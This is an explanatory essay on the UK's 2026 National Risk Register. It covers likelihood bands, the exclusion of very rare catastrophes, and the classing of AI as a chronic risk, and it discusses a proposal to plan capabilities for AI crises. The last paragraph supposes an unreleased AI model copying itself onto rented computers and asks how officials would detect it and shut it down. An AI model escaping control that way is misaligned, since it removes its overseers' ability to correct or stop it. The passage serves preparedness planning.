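The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026 as the public version of an internal security assessment. It contains 95 risks, each described as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials rate each risk's impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. They assess likelihood over the next two years for deliberate attacks, because such threats change quickly, and over five years for everything else.

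One of the highest-ranked risks is "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. Officials give it the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%, assuming up to half the population develops symptoms. The band seems reasonable given the historical record. If an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 happens every 59 years on average, as Marani and colleagues estimated, the probability of at least one within five years is about 8%. Pandemics are a familiar kind of risk, even if the pathogen is new, and a band is precise enough for planning hospital capacity.

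Bands work less well for rarer and larger catastrophes. The lowest band includes probabilities of both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, which would justify very different spending. Mengesha and colleagues report that the internal assessment also excludes emerging risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Such a rule would exclude the impact of a 1-km asteroid, which happens about once in 640,000 years, however well astronomers know the rate. The rule also applies regardless of how many people a risk could kill. A risk at that threshold has a probability of about 0.005% over five years, and if it threatened a billion deaths, halving it for those five years would be worth $25 billion by the earlier calculation.

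The government classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually harms the country, and does not place AI as such in any band. According to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, traditional assessments based on probability are less effective for such risks, so it uses scenarios and workshops. Its entry on AI covers dangers such as disinformation, lost jobs and help for criminals. But a loss of control over an AI system could be a sudden emergency, which fits badly into a category for gradual harm. When asked whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister Jarvis (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government's science and technology department kept such scenarios in a separate AI risk register.

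Governments can prepare for some emergencies without ranking them. British officials already plan for consequences that many risks share, such as the failure of essential services. Mengesha and colleagues propose doing the same for AI by imagining many different crises and working out what the government would need to be able to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, someone would need to notice, and an agency would need to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. In a pilot, the team found that mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful under most of the strategies it considered. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the ranking of capabilities may change, but officials can check whether they have the legal power to shut down a data centre without estimating how likely they are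 to need it.
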